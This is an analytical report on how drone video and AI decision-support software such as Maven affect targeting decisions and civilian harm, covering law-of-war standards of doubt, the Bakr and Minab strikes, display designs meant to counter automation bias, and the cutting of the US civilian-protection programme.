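People could argue about what the men in the boat strike were doing. But in the Ukrainian province of Kherson, UN investigators concluded that drone operators knew they were looking at civilians and attacked them because they were civilians.

The Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine reported in May 2025 that Russian forces had used small drones against people going about their daily lives on the Ukrainian-held bank of the Dnipro river. The operators could follow a person on live video until the moment of attack. The commission found that they had deliberately targeted civilians, and that the killings amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. Russia denies targeting civilians and has not cooperated with the commission, so the investigators had to infer intent from witnesses, recordings and the pattern of attacks.

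Confirmation bias, narrow fields of view and bad radio links cannot explain attacks like these. Distance cannot explain them either, since the operators were far closer to their victims than a crew in Nevada is to Afghanistan. Better cameras would only have helped the operators find people. The defenders' argument assumes a crew that wants to spare civilians and commanders who insist on it. Hours of clear video can save lives under those conditions, but otherwise the same video helps an operator chase someone down a street.

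Telegram channels published the drone cameras' recordings of the attacks, apparently to celebrate them and frighten residents. The commission used this footage as evidence against the forces that had filmed it.

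## What does the law of war require of a decision made from a picture?

UN investigators found that drone operators in Kherson attacked people they knew to be civilians. Such attacks are crimes whatever the quality of the video. The law is harder to apply when attackers kill civilians they honestly took for fighters. These attackers must still follow the rules of distinction, precaution and proportionality, but each rule depends on facts that they must establish, often from a screen.

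The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but most of its targeting rules bind them as customary law, which forms when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it.

### What an attacker has to find out

Under the principle of distinction, whether attackers may target people depends on who those people are and what they are doing. Attackers may target members of enemy forces and armed groups, but may target a civilian only while that person takes a direct part in the fighting. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, give the example of someone digging a hole beside a road, who might be planting a bomb. A drone can show that the person is digging, but not the reason for it.

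Proportionality also covers people the camera may not show, because it concerns the civilian harm that an attack "may be expected to cause". Schmitt and Schauss would count even unlikely harm, weighted by its probability, as long as it is more than speculation. Suppose a strike on a house would kill everyone inside, and there is a 20 percent chance that a family of six is there. The estimate should then include 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 expected deaths, although counting only the people visible on the video would give zero.

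Under the rule of precaution, those who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify the target. Feasible means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. Schmitt and Schauss argue that even an attacker who is certain enough to fire must still use any feasible check if more than speculative doubt remains. Danger to the attacker's own forces can make a check less feasible but does not automatically excuse skipping it.

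The law judges these decisions by the information reasonably available at the time. If it judged by results, it would condemn a careful commander whom the enemy had deceived and clear a reckless one who happened to hit fighters. The available information can include more than the picture. The British military manual, for example, refers to information "from all sources". The messages about World Central Kitchen's cars were arguably available to the officers who had not read them. It is less clear whether the war room in the al-Samouni case had the relevant information available, since another unit held it.

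### How much doubt is too much?

Article 50 of the protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Taken literally, this would forbid almost any attack on someone without a uniform. The negotiators never settled how much doubt was needed for the rule to apply. They rejected an Australian proposal to presume that people were civilians until their status was "otherwise established". They also rejected a Belgian and British proposal that would have ended the presumption once there were reasonable grounds to expect a hostile act.

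Schmitt and Schauss review several later answers, including those by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, and by the legal scholars Geoffrey Corn and Adil Haque.

| Source | How certain an attacker must be |
|---|---|
| British military manual | Free of "substantial doubt", though commanders may still protect their troops |
| ICRC guidance, 2009 | As certain as the circumstances reasonably allow, considering the intelligence, the urgency and the harm a mistake would cause |
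| Corn | Reasonable suspicion for regular enemy forces, but more likely than not for civilians thought to be fighting |
| Haque | The evidence must clearly favour a lawful target, with more certainty required for less dangerous people |
| Schmitt and Schauss | Less certain as the military value of the target rises |

US forces in Afghanistan and Iraq defined positive identification as "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate. Schmitt and Schauss regard this as a way of applying the principle of distinction and warn that the word "positive" wrongly suggests a fixed legal threshold.

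They express their own view as a comparison:

value of the desired effect × chance of achieving it > value of the unintended harm × chance of causing it

The chance of achieving the effect depends on whether the identification is right, whether the weapon kills the target, and whether the death has the wider result the attacker wants, such as disrupting enemy command. The chance of unintended harm depends on whether the identification is wrong and whether the weapon kills the person. For a single person, the weapon is equally likely to kill either way, so that factor cancels out. If the death would certainly bring the wider result, the test becomes:

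p × V > (1 − p) × H

Here p is the chance that the identification is right, V is the value of the desired effect, and H is the value given to the harm if the person is really a civilian. The attack passes if p is greater than H ÷ (V + H).

| Value of the desired effect | Certainty needed |
|---|---|
| A quarter of the harm to a civilian | More than 80% |
| Equal to it | More than 50% |
| Four times as great | More than 20% |

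Schmitt and Schauss warn against using their formulas as arithmetic, and nobody can measure V or H. But the last row would allow an attack on someone who is probably a civilian. Haque would forbid this however valuable the target, arguing that killing an innocent person is worse than sparing a dangerous one who may go on to kill. Haque's minimum is closer to the wording of Article 50, which does not mention the target's value, while the sliding scale is closer to military manuals, which let commanders consider the risk to their troops.

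### The American Manual's change of position

The US Defense Department used to deny in its Law of War Manual that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. It reversed this position in July 2023, as *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024) explains. Commanders must now presume that a person or object is protected from attack unless the available information indicates a military objective.

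Attackers may still act with "some doubt" if they do so in good faith, take feasible precautions to verify the target and meet their other duties to reduce the risk to civilians. Good faith means an "honest and genuine belief" that the target is lawful. The Manual sets no fixed standard of proof, but it rules out speculation and says that being a male of military age is not enough to make someone a target. Under the Manual, the screeners' count of 21 such men at Uruzgan could not have justified the strike by itself. The crew also had reports of weapons and Taliban radio traffic, so a lawyer would have to ask how strongly this evidence implicated the people in the vehicles.

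In Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, who teach law at West Point, object to the word "presumption". They point out that under Article 50, people whose status is in doubt shall be "considered" civilians, while under Article 52, objects whose status is in doubt shall be "presumed" to be in civilian use. They think "considered", the softer word, suits soldiers who must decide quickly and have no legal training. But participants in the treaty negotiations wrote in a commentary, quoted by Schmitt and Schauss, that the two words mean the same thing here.

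Nasu and Watts are more convincing when they say that the Manual goes further than the treaty, since the treaty's rule applies only in case of doubt and the Manual's presumption applies from the start. They worry that troops will hesitate in combat. The practical difference may be small, though, because a commander can overcome the presumption and still have some doubt. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, finds that the revision significantly changed the department's interpretation of the law but created confusion about how to apply it.

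Commanders also need independent lawyers to tell them when their doubt is too great. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) accuses Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth of undermining legal oversight by replacing the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force.

### The legal reasoning in the Bakr case

Krebs describes three ways aerial visuals affect how armed forces apply these rules. The visuals supply the facts, shape which precautions count as feasible, and affect how much doubt decision-makers feel. The Israeli strike that killed four boys on a Gaza beach in 2014 involved all three.

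The main fact came from the video, which showed several figures running into a Hamas compound. To justify taking them for fighters, officials cited the intelligence about the site, the previous day's strike, the supposedly closed compound, and a Hamas attack on an Israeli base at Zikim that summer. These were all reasons to expect fighters, but not reasons to think that the figures on the screen were adults.

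The same video then served as the precaution. An army with drones can check more than an army without them, so the law may require it to do more. The American Manual lists viewing a target from surveillance aircraft as one feasible precaution. In the Bakr case, the forces also judged proportionality from the video. They saw no civilians on it, so they expected no civilian harm.

This check could add very little. In an invented example, an officer first puts the chance that a running figure is a child at 30 percent. If 95 percent of men and 90 percent of 10-year-olds look like adults on the video, seeing what looks like an adult lowers that chance only to 29 percent.

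The officers nevertheless felt sure. Krebs argues that certainty about what is on the screen can overshadow uncertainty about what is outside it. In line with this, the operators radioed doubts about bystanders after the first missile, but not about the running figures.

Krebs also criticises Schmitt and Schauss for assuming that decision-makers weigh information rationally. Their formula requires a probability, and a biased viewer will supply the wrong one. In the earlier example of a car and five suspicious cues, the crew put the chance of a threat at 71 percent when it was 2.5 percent. If the desired effect and the harm are given equal value, the crew's figure easily passes the test, but with the correct figure the desired effect would have to be worth about 40 times the harm.

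The law partly guards against this by requiring a belief to be reasonable as well as honest. But a mistake that most trained officers would make may look reasonable. Central Command's investigators called the errors in the Kabul strike "unavoidable given the circumstances", even though they had identified confirmation bias.

#### The Attorney General's viewpoint

Israel's Attorney General acknowledged in 2019 that journalists' photographs from the ground clearly showed children, but rejected the families' appeal. The decision held that the law required judging the attack from the perspective of the person who approved it, who had relied on the aerial video.

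This is the right starting point, but it does not settle whether relying on the video alone was lawful, because the approving officer also had to consider what other information was reasonably available. Nobody has shown that the journalists' view was available, but the forces could have used the drone to look for the fence and guarded gate that supposedly kept civilians out. In an earlier Israeli Supreme Court ruling on targeted killings, Justice Dorit Beinisch wrote that the information identifying a target must be "well based, strong, and convincing". An intelligence officer's "feeling" that the figures were adults does not meet that standard, though the judges who later turned down the families' petition had seen confidential intelligence that may have been stronger.

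The second missile is harder to defend. The operators had expressed doubt about civilians on the beach. In Schmitt and Schauss's view, that doubt required them to make any feasible check. Waiting for an answer might have let the suspected fighters escape, but the drone was already watching them and nobody has described an immediate threat to Israeli troops.

### Does the standard excuse a poor choice of camera?

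If the law considers only what the approving officer could see, an army has an incentive to keep poor cameras, because an officer who cannot tell children from adults on the video has a defence that a better camera would take away. Holder and colleagues argue more broadly that drone operations have particular interpretations of the law built into them, so that the people involved can produce "legal" strikes while responsibility is spread across a large organisation. The Bakr case fits this description, since the video supplied both the reason to attack and the evidence that the attack was lawful.

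Defenders of the standard reply that it is unfair to judge commanders in hindsight. Once everyone knows that the victims were children, their size and way of running seem obvious, and so does the question someone should have asked. Nasu and Watts complain that critics already treat civilian deaths as proof that forces failed to take precautions. The public also cannot see what a commander knew, so its quick verdicts are unreliable. Trumbull argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026) that the law is poorly suited to giving the public the immediate clarity it wants after such attacks.

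But an investigator can examine the choice of camera without hindsight, by asking what the planners knew before the strike about the camera's limits, the distance and the public beach beside the compound. The duty to verify targets, in Article 57, applies to those who plan an attack as well as to the officer who approves it. The standard therefore excuses a poor choice of camera only if investigators ignore the planning that came before the approval.

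The objection is stronger when officials chose the equipment years earlier and the planners had nothing better. Those officials did not plan or decide on a particular attack, so Article 57 does not clearly apply to them. Article 36 of the protocol requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare, but it is debatable whether a camera used to find targets counts as one of these.

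### When the information comes from software

Decision-support systems raise the same difficulty. A commander can honestly believe a label without knowing how often such labels are wrong. For example, a commander told only that the detector described earlier was 98 percent accurate could act on its alerts in good faith even where fewer than 5 percent of them were right.

Feasible precautions offer more protection here than good faith does. The Manual's first example of a precaution is reviewing the accuracy and reliability of the information behind an identification. For software, that means knowing its error rate under similar conditions. If nobody has measured that rate before the operation, the commander will need other evidence before relying on the label.

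The list also includes checking locations against no-strike lists and reviewing previously approved targets at reasonable intervals. Both are relevant to the school in Minab. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, the certainty required depends partly on urgency, and there is usually more time to check a building that has been on a target list for years than a moving car. Whether anyone broke the law at Minab depends on who had the newer information and who could reasonably have obtained it.

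Kahn and colleagues cite works, including a 2025 article by the legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, warning that poorly introduced decision-support systems could lead operators to accept a machine's output passively. Some scholars fear that this would undermine compliance with the law of war. Kahn and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to human error, unless an armed force's procedures tell operators to follow recommendations without thinking critically. That exception matters legally because an operator who obeys such a procedure has not independently tried to verify the target, and the commanders who wrote it share responsibility for the omission.

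In May 2025, a UN group of government experts on autonomous weapons included in its provisional text a call for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias "as much as possible". The group deals with weapons that select and attack targets themselves, so the text would not necessarily cover software that only advises a person.

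## Which changes to the display help people doubt the picture?

Armed forces can try to reduce automation bias and the misreading of video by changing what the screen shows. Designers have proposed many such changes but have seldom tested them with people who fly drones or review their video. No published experiment seems to have measured whether a new display keeps a crew from firing at the wrong people. Most of the evidence comes from office workers and volunteers doing easier tasks.

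### Marking blind spots

A simple map beside the video could outline the ground the camera covers. In the 1-degree example, the picture is about 87 metres wide, so on a map of one square kilometre the outline would enclose less than 1 percent of the area. The map could also mark the ground the camera has already covered. With a 3D model of the district, software could shade areas hidden behind walls or under roofs.

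In the Bakr case, a trail would have shown the approving officer whether the drone's camera had ever pointed at the fence and gate that supposedly kept civilians out. In Kabul, with shading on the display, the strike cell might have remembered that it could not see the whole courtyard.

Nobody seems to have tested either aid with drone crews. Both take up screen space, and checking the map means looking away from the video. Every picture has blind spots, so the marks would always be on screen and a crew would probably stop noticing them. Shading might work better if it appeared only when the crew aimed at a house with a partly hidden yard. Shading also depends on an accurate model. If a family has built a wall since the model was made, the software will leave the ground behind it unshaded, and the crew may assume that ground is empty.

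### Live video inside a stored landscape

Some displays set the video into a computer-drawn landscape. *Comparing Situation Awareness for Two Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Human Interface Approaches* (Drury, Richer and colleagues, 2006) compared such a display with video alone. The 12 participants worked for a technology company and were not drone operators. They searched simulated drone video for lost hunters in orange jackets and marked each one on a paper map. Everyone did one run of about 13 minutes with each display.

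The plain display showed the video in a fixed window. The other display placed the same video where it belonged in the landscape and tilted it as the drone turned, with a transparent silhouette of the drone in front.

| Result | Video in a landscape | Video alone |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on the map | 54 mm | 66 mm |
| Hunters marked in more than one place | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Feeling of knowing where the drone was (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 2.7 |
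| Preference for the display (1 to 7) | 5.8 | 2.2 |

The landscape improved orientation only a little. The map was about 250 mm wide, so the average error was still a fifth of its width. Even with the landscape, participants rated their sense of the drone's position just below the middle of the scale. The landscape helped them place what they had seen, but they missed about three hunters with either display, so it didn't clearly help them see more.

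The difference in accuracy is also fragile. Participants often left a hunter off the map when they were unsure of the position, and Drury and colleagues counted each missing mark as an error of 125 mm. One person marked no hunters with plain video and so was given an error of 125 mm for the whole run. In the published scores, the gap without this person shrinks from 12.5 mm to about 10 mm and is no longer statistically significant.

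A stored landscape can also help an operator who switches between drones. *Get-in-the-Zone (GITZ) Transition Display Format* (Lefebvre, Wright and colleagues, 2008) reports a test of an animated change of view at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The first drone's video fades into matching synthetic imagery. The viewpoint then climbs until the surroundings are visible and descends to the second drone's view, where the imagery fades into live video. Symbols mark threats and landmarks along the way.

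Thirteen people used the animation in a simulation with four drones. They felt more aware of the situation than they did without it, but they did no better on a test of what they knew about the situation. They found and marked targets only slightly faster. But their first camera movement was more accurate, and the camera took a shorter path to the target. The animation did not worsen their performance on other tasks.

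The design team aimed for a transition of five to seven seconds. In that time, a car at 50 km/h travels 70 to 97 metres, about the width of the 1-degree view, while the main screen shows synthetic ground instead of the car. An operator with a quiet surveillance task could spare those seconds more easily than one following a vehicle.

Users can feel more aware without being more aware, so asking them may be a misleading way to judge a display. Thirteen people are too few to rule out a real gain in awareness. But a display that raised confidence without adding knowledge would make a crew less inclined to doubt what they see.

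### When the landscape is older than the video

A landscape drawn from stored terrain fills in the ground around the video, which helps the crew orient themselves but can also mislead them. Suppose the stored terrain shows an empty field beside a road, but displaced families have since pitched tents there. The live video covers only the road. The field around it looks complete, lines up with the video and contains no people. With a plain black border, the crew would at least know that they could not see the field.

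The problem gets worse when the software blends the two sources. Lefebvre and colleagues describe a setting that adjusts the transparency of synthetic imagery laid over the video and, at its maximum, replaces the video entirely. They suggest this could help an operator keep track of the situation when the link is poor or the weather is bad, but that is also when the operator can least easily check the stored scene against a live one.

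Neither experiment gave participants an outdated landscape, so the results give some information about the benefit of an overlay but don't show how often people would notice that part of it was wrong. In the hunters task, a wrong position would have sent rescuers to the wrong hillside, whereas a wrong landscape in a targeting display could hide a reason not to fire.

One possible answer is a 3D model that drones update with their own pictures and that records when each part was last updated. The display could show recent parts in full colour, fade older ones to grey and leave parts that no drone has seen blank. The model would still help viewers orient themselves, and the tent field would appear as grey ground with the date of its last update.

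Keeping such a model up to date takes flying time. Covering a square kilometre in the detail of the 1-degree view takes about 130 frames, even with no overlap. At five seconds per frame, that takes 11 minutes, during which the drone can't follow anyone. A wide view would take less time and would update the shapes of the buildings, but it wouldn't show people.

How quickly a picture becomes unreliable also depends on what it shows. A picture from last week is usually good enough for a wall, but a person who runs at 5 metres per second can be 600 metres away after two minutes. The safest design might leave people and vehicles out of the stored model, so that nobody assumes a street is empty now because it looks empty in the model. Updating a building's image in infrared would give it a new date but would not show an emblem painted on its roof, so the record should include the type of sensor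 as well as the time.

### Showing how old an item is, and where it came from

The same idea applies to entries in a target database, where the useful date is that of the evidence, not the last approval. A source label can also stop a crew from counting two items as separate confirmations when both come from one informant.

Colours and outlines alone cannot show how old the evidence is. According to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, Maven's map outlines possible targets in yellow and shows schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue. A school that the database still lists as a naval base gets the wrong colour, and that colour would look just as definite whether the evidence was a day or ten years old.

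The strike on the school in Minab is the closest thing to a field test of age warnings, and the result is discouraging. Commanders bypassed warnings in both of the US military's target databases, according to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, summarising CNN's reporting. Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after ‘bypassed warnings’ about outdated target info* adds that senior officials received messages that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted".

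The commanders were short of time. Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets, and staff concentrated on missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile threats to US forces. Lower-ranked entries stayed as they were, and some were a decade old. Time pressure was a poor reason not to check the school, since the building could not move. A warning that applies to hundreds of entries also does little to help a commander choose which to check first. A warning that combined the age of the evidence with signs of civilian use nearby might have moved the school up the list.

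Taking a fresh look at every target would have been a large but not unreasonable amount of work. US forces had hit 13,000 targets after a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). At 20 minutes each, checking them would take about 4,300 hours, or a month's work for 27 full-time analysts. The analysts would need recent images and the right training, and both can be scarce. Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's first director, said that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting posts (*The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets but*, The Decoder, 2026).

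Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that armed forces use these systems mainly to produce as many targets as possible. A date on the screen works against that aim because the user has to stop and act on it.

### What changed in Maven after Minab

After the strike, Palantir revised Maven in dozens of ways together with Central Command and the Pentagon office that runs the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting from September 2026. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military also added more open-source information about civilian activity and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets.

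Open sources could have helped at Minab, where an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth years before the strike. Some targeting experts have suggested an automatic check against services such as Google Maps, with mismatches sent to a person for review. Public maps contain errors and cover some places thinly, so a school's absence from one is weak evidence that no school is there.

Even with these changes, Maven cannot correct the military's official databases, so an analyst who resolves a flag in Maven still depends on someone else to fix the entry. Until then, another program that draws on the old entry could bring the mistake back. The main database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input, according to The Decoder, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

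Neither the military nor Palantir seems to have published a test of the new checks. An invented example shows what such a test would have to measure. Suppose 96 of 1,000 entries are wrong, as in the earlier case of a list that nobody had updated for ten years, and the software flags 80 percent of the wrong entries and 10 percent of the right ones.

| Entries | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
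| Wrong | 77 | 19 |
| Right | 90 | 814 |

Analysts would have 167 flags to check, more than half of them false. At 20 minutes each, this would take about 56 hours. If they resolved every flag correctly, the number of wrong entries would fall from 96 to 19.

However, the 19 wrong entries without a flag are now harder to find. Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old information before it could do so reliably. Now that it flags some, they have more reason to trust an entry without a flag, since only about 2 percent of those would be wrong. But if staff used to catch 80 of the 96 wrong entries by hand and stopped because the software now checks for them, 19 mistakes would get through instead of 16. A test of the software alone would not show this increase, because it depends on what staff do once they have the software.

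### Showing doubt and rival interpretations

Software could easily show its second-highest score as well as the highest, for example "truck 0.81, ambulance 0.15". For a human report, the display could record who is unsure and about what. The captain at Uruzgan heard "possible children" over the radio but had no way of knowing either.

The evidence on confidence scores comes from far outside drone work. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, had people predict strangers' incomes with help from a model. Seeing the model's confidence helped people trust it more when it was more likely to be right, but that alone did not improve their final decisions. They often had no information beyond what the model had, so they had no good answer of their own when its confidence was low. A screener with the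 same 13 pixels as the software is in much the same position, but someone with a radio link to the village can get information the software lacks.

A low confidence score is most useful if it prompts the crew to get other information, such as a closer view or a call to troops nearby. Confidence scores can do harm if nobody has checked them under the conditions of the mission, because an inaccurate score such as 0.81 looks more scientific than the word "probably".

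A display can also show rival interpretations of the same image. In Kabul, the strike cell's display could have listed water containers as an alternative to "explosives in the boot", with a column for evidence that would distinguish the two. Intelligence agencies already teach a method of this kind, called analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst lists several explanations in a table and checks each piece of evidence against all of them.

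Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested this method in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*. They randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not. Those who used it did not follow all its steps, the evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate. The result is hard to dismiss because these analysts resemble screeners more than the participants in most of the other experiments do.

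One line giving the most likely innocent explanation might work better than a whole table, because it takes only seconds to write. Filling in the table takes longer than the two minutes the strike cell had after the gate closed behind the car. The line's value depends on someone knowing what is ordinary in that place, since a crew who have never seen anyone in Kabul carry water home will not think of that explanation.

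### Giving messages the same prominence as video

A line of text in a chat window competes with moving video for the viewer's attention. A display could show an urgent message at the edge of the video, play a sound or read the message aloud in a synthetic voice, and keep the message on screen until someone acknowledges it.

Operators can hear an alert without looking away from the video. In *Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Dixon, Wickens and Chang (2005) tested auditory alerts with 36 licensed pilots, who flew one or two simulated drones while searching for targets and monitoring the aircraft's systems. The alerts reduced interference between the tasks and improved overall performance. But they concerned the running of the mission, and none contradicted what the pilot thought the video showed. Nobody seems to have tested alerts that do this with McGuirl and colleagues'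 fire commanders, who would be obvious participants because they missed changes that other sources reported.

Israeli officers had not read the messages about World Central Kitchen's cars, so a message that stayed on the drone operators' screen might have saved seven people. In the Uruzgan strike, the mission intelligence coordinator in Nevada read and answered the screener's message that the vehicles were leaving the area, so making it larger would have changed little there. Sending it automatically to everyone with a say in the strike might have changed a good deal, though the captain would still have needed a device to receive it.

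Each alert interrupts someone. A team could tolerate an alert for each of the 60 or so intelligence reports before the Kabul strike, which came about every 36 minutes on average. But a busy chat room might produce several messages a minute, and if each one made a sound, the crew would soon turn the sound off. The display needs a rule for which messages trigger an alert, such as any that mention a child or report that the target is someone else. A simple word search would catch "2 children at the rear of the SUV" but could miss "the short ones are back".

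### Asking for a judgement before showing the machine's

A display can hold the software's label back until the viewer has entered an answer.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two related designs in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 participants chose ways to cut the carbohydrate in meals, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. Taken together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The most helpful designs were also the least popular, so a military that chose displays by asking its operators might well reject them.

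Answering before the machine does will not always stop people from deferring to it. Holbrook's participants also answered first, and still reversed more than half of their identifications when the robot disagreed. A first answer gives people something to defend, but they will not defend it if they have little confidence in it. They may also defend it when they are wrong and the machine is right.

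Drone video adds a practical difficulty, because the software's box is often what draws the viewer's attention to a person. A display could show the box without its label and reveal the label only after the viewer has said what they see. The box would still hint that something there matters. In the earlier example with 209 alerts, ten seconds for each first answer would add about 35 minutes of work. That seems acceptable over a day of surveillance, but not when troops are under fire. The method also wouldn't help viewers find objects that the software has missed.

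Recording the screener's first answer also lets the next person in the chain, or an investigator, see when the final answer was not independent of the label. For example, the screener might type "adult with tool" and change it to "fighter with rifle" after the label appears.

### Explanations

Software can also give a reason for its label. It might highlight the pixels that led it to report a rifle, or state that a car matches a suspect's vehicle in colour and route. In principle, viewers can then catch a wrong label by checking the reason, for example by seeing that the highlighted "rifle" is a shadow.

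People often take an explanation as a sign that the advice is good. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people AI advice on the tone of product reviews and on questions from a law school admission test. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve their performance with the AI beyond what the advice alone achieved.

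Explanations can raise a crew's overall accuracy while leading them to act on more wrong labels. Suppose 900 of 1,000 labels are right. Without explanations, a crew accept 80 percent of the right labels and 30 percent of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 90 percent and 45 percent. Their overall accuracy rises from 79 percent to about 87 percent, but they also act on 45 wrong labels instead of 30. If those labels mark civilians as fighters, the crew would kill more civilians with explanations than without them.

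Explanations can help when they make a mistake easy to spot. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. People relied less on its wrong answers when checking took less effort. Anyone can see that a route through a maze wall is wrong, but highlighted pixels on a blurred figure don't show whether it is holding a rifle or a shovel, because the two have much the same outline.

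A targeting display may explain its labels better by linking to evidence that an analyst can inspect. For example, it could show the note "Listed as a naval base on the basis of a 2013 image" with that image next to the latest one, which would let the analyst see a new fence and a play area in a few seconds. An explanation such as "Matches the pattern of a military compound" would only give the analyst another reason to agree with the label.

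## Which procedures and training keep human judgement engaged?

A display can show doubts about a target, but someone still needs the time to consider them and the authority to stop the strike. Procedures and training can help with both. The most detailed attempt so far was a 2022 American plan. After February 2025, the Pentagon lost most of the staff who worked on it, before anyone had measured whether it prevented mistakes.

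### Krebs's five recommendations

Krebs drew five recommendations from the four mistaken strikes. The examples in this table illustrate those recommendations, and some come from strikes that Krebs did not study.

| Recommendation | What it could have meant in practice |
|---|---|
| Disclose the limits of the data | Telling the officer who approved the Gaza beach strike that a 10-year-old could look like a man on the video |
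| Carry disagreements forward | Telling the captain at Khod that the screeners thought the vehicles were leaving |
| Compare the video with other sources as a routine | Reading the messages about World Central Kitchen's cars before firing on them |
| Train decision-makers in the limits of the view from above, its dehumanising effects and the biases it can trigger | Showing the Kabul strike cell beforehand how a day of errands can resemble preparations for an attack |
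| Investigate how people and machines worked together | Asking why Israeli officers took firewood for rockets |

A routine comparison has an advantage over a rule to check when unsure, because people affected by confirmation bias often feel sure. In the Bakr case, such a rule would not have made the drone operators look at the running figures again.

Passing on disagreements is hard. The political scientist Robert Jervis found that US intelligence agencies based judgements about Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction on earlier judgements, without carrying over the uncertainty in them. At Khod, the pilot instead added a "possible" that the screeners had not written. A useful message would record who disagrees, what they think the video shows, and what could settle the question. But commanders would soon ignore such messages if they received one for every small difference, so staff would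 have to report only the disagreements that could change the decision to strike.

Krebs offers these ideas for further development and did not test them.

### The American plan of 2022

The US Department of Defense published its *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* in August 2022, a year after the Kabul strike. One of the plan's 11 objectives was to reduce misidentification of targets, including mistakes caused by confirmation bias.

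The main safeguard was the red team, trained staff who challenge a plan by acting as a "devil's advocate" and considering how it looks to the enemy and to civilians. Eight of the military's major commands were to get two such reviewers each immediately and four later, and the Army was to open a school for them. In a case like Kabul, a red team might have asked what else the men could be loading into the car, and whether anyone had checked the number plate. Its members could advise the commander but had no veto.

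Commands also had to train staff on cognitive bias before deployment and again on arrival. Each command was to publish a policy on positive identification, covering which sources count and how certain staff must be about a target's location and function. The armed services and intelligence agencies were to review how they taught imagery analysts to tell civilians from fighters.

The plan also dealt with missing information. Each command was eventually to have a small team to describe civilian life around possible targets. The team could include an intelligence analyst, a specialist in the local population, a civil engineer and an urban planner. Intelligence officials were to add information about civilians, including the locations and movements of aid organisations, to national databases. A red team needs this kind of evidence when it questions an old database entry.

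In December 2023 the Department of Defense's formal instruction *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023) made much of this standing policy. It requires the armed forces to train staff, assess possible civilian harm and share the lessons. But it also states that these requirements go beyond the law of war and give nobody a right to sue, so a commander who skipped a required bias course would break policy but not necessarily the law.

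### What survived the cuts

The plan was behind schedule before the cuts. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that 14 parts of the department had trouble hiring and training qualified people. The committee in charge did not settle which office was responsible for each task until December 2024. Two months later, the inspectors rated the work on misidentification only partly complete.

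Early in 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked senior commanders to choose between three ways of cutting the military's civilian-protection programme. Nine chose the smallest cut, which would remove 65 percent of the staff, and two rejected all three options, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Central Command warned of "an increased risk of target misidentification". The Army's civilian leadership wanted to abolish the programme. The programme's staff fell from just under 200 to about two dozen, some of them part-time.

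| Part of the programme | Before the cuts | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trains and advises commands | 40 staff | 9 staff |
| Specialists at Central Command | 16 | 1 |
| Red team school | First course in autumn 2023 | Army stopped paying for instructors |
| Shared database on civilian harm | Due to open in October 2025 | Army stopped paying for development |
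| Steering committee | Seven meetings in two years | No meetings from January to September 2025 |

The instruction remained in force after most of the people who were supposed to apply it were gone, as did two federal laws that require a policy on civilian casualties and a working Center of Excellence. The DoD Office of Inspector General reported in May 2026 that the department had not fully achieved any of the 11 objectives by the September 2025 deadline. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, argued that the department complied with the laws because it had appointed a responsible official and the centre still had full-time staff. The inspectors replied that the laws also assign specific work to the official and the centre. The inspectors have the better argument, since a centre can have staff without being able to do its job.

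Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the remaining staff could not investigate major incidents, including the strike on the school in Minab. The centre was also developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments of civilian harm. Wes Bryant, who led those assessments until the cuts, said the centre had "little to no influence" on operations.

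In April 2026 Colby proposed rebuilding the programme with 70 full-time staff. At the end of August the Pentagon was still considering a partial restoration, according to WNMU-FM's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026). In September it sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters on protecting civilians, part of an effort the United States had co-founded, according to Allam and Rose's *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (2026).

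Eleven senators linked the school strike to the cuts. The cuts may have removed a chance to catch the mistake, but the outdated entry predated them by years, and a full staff of 16 might still have missed it among so many targets.

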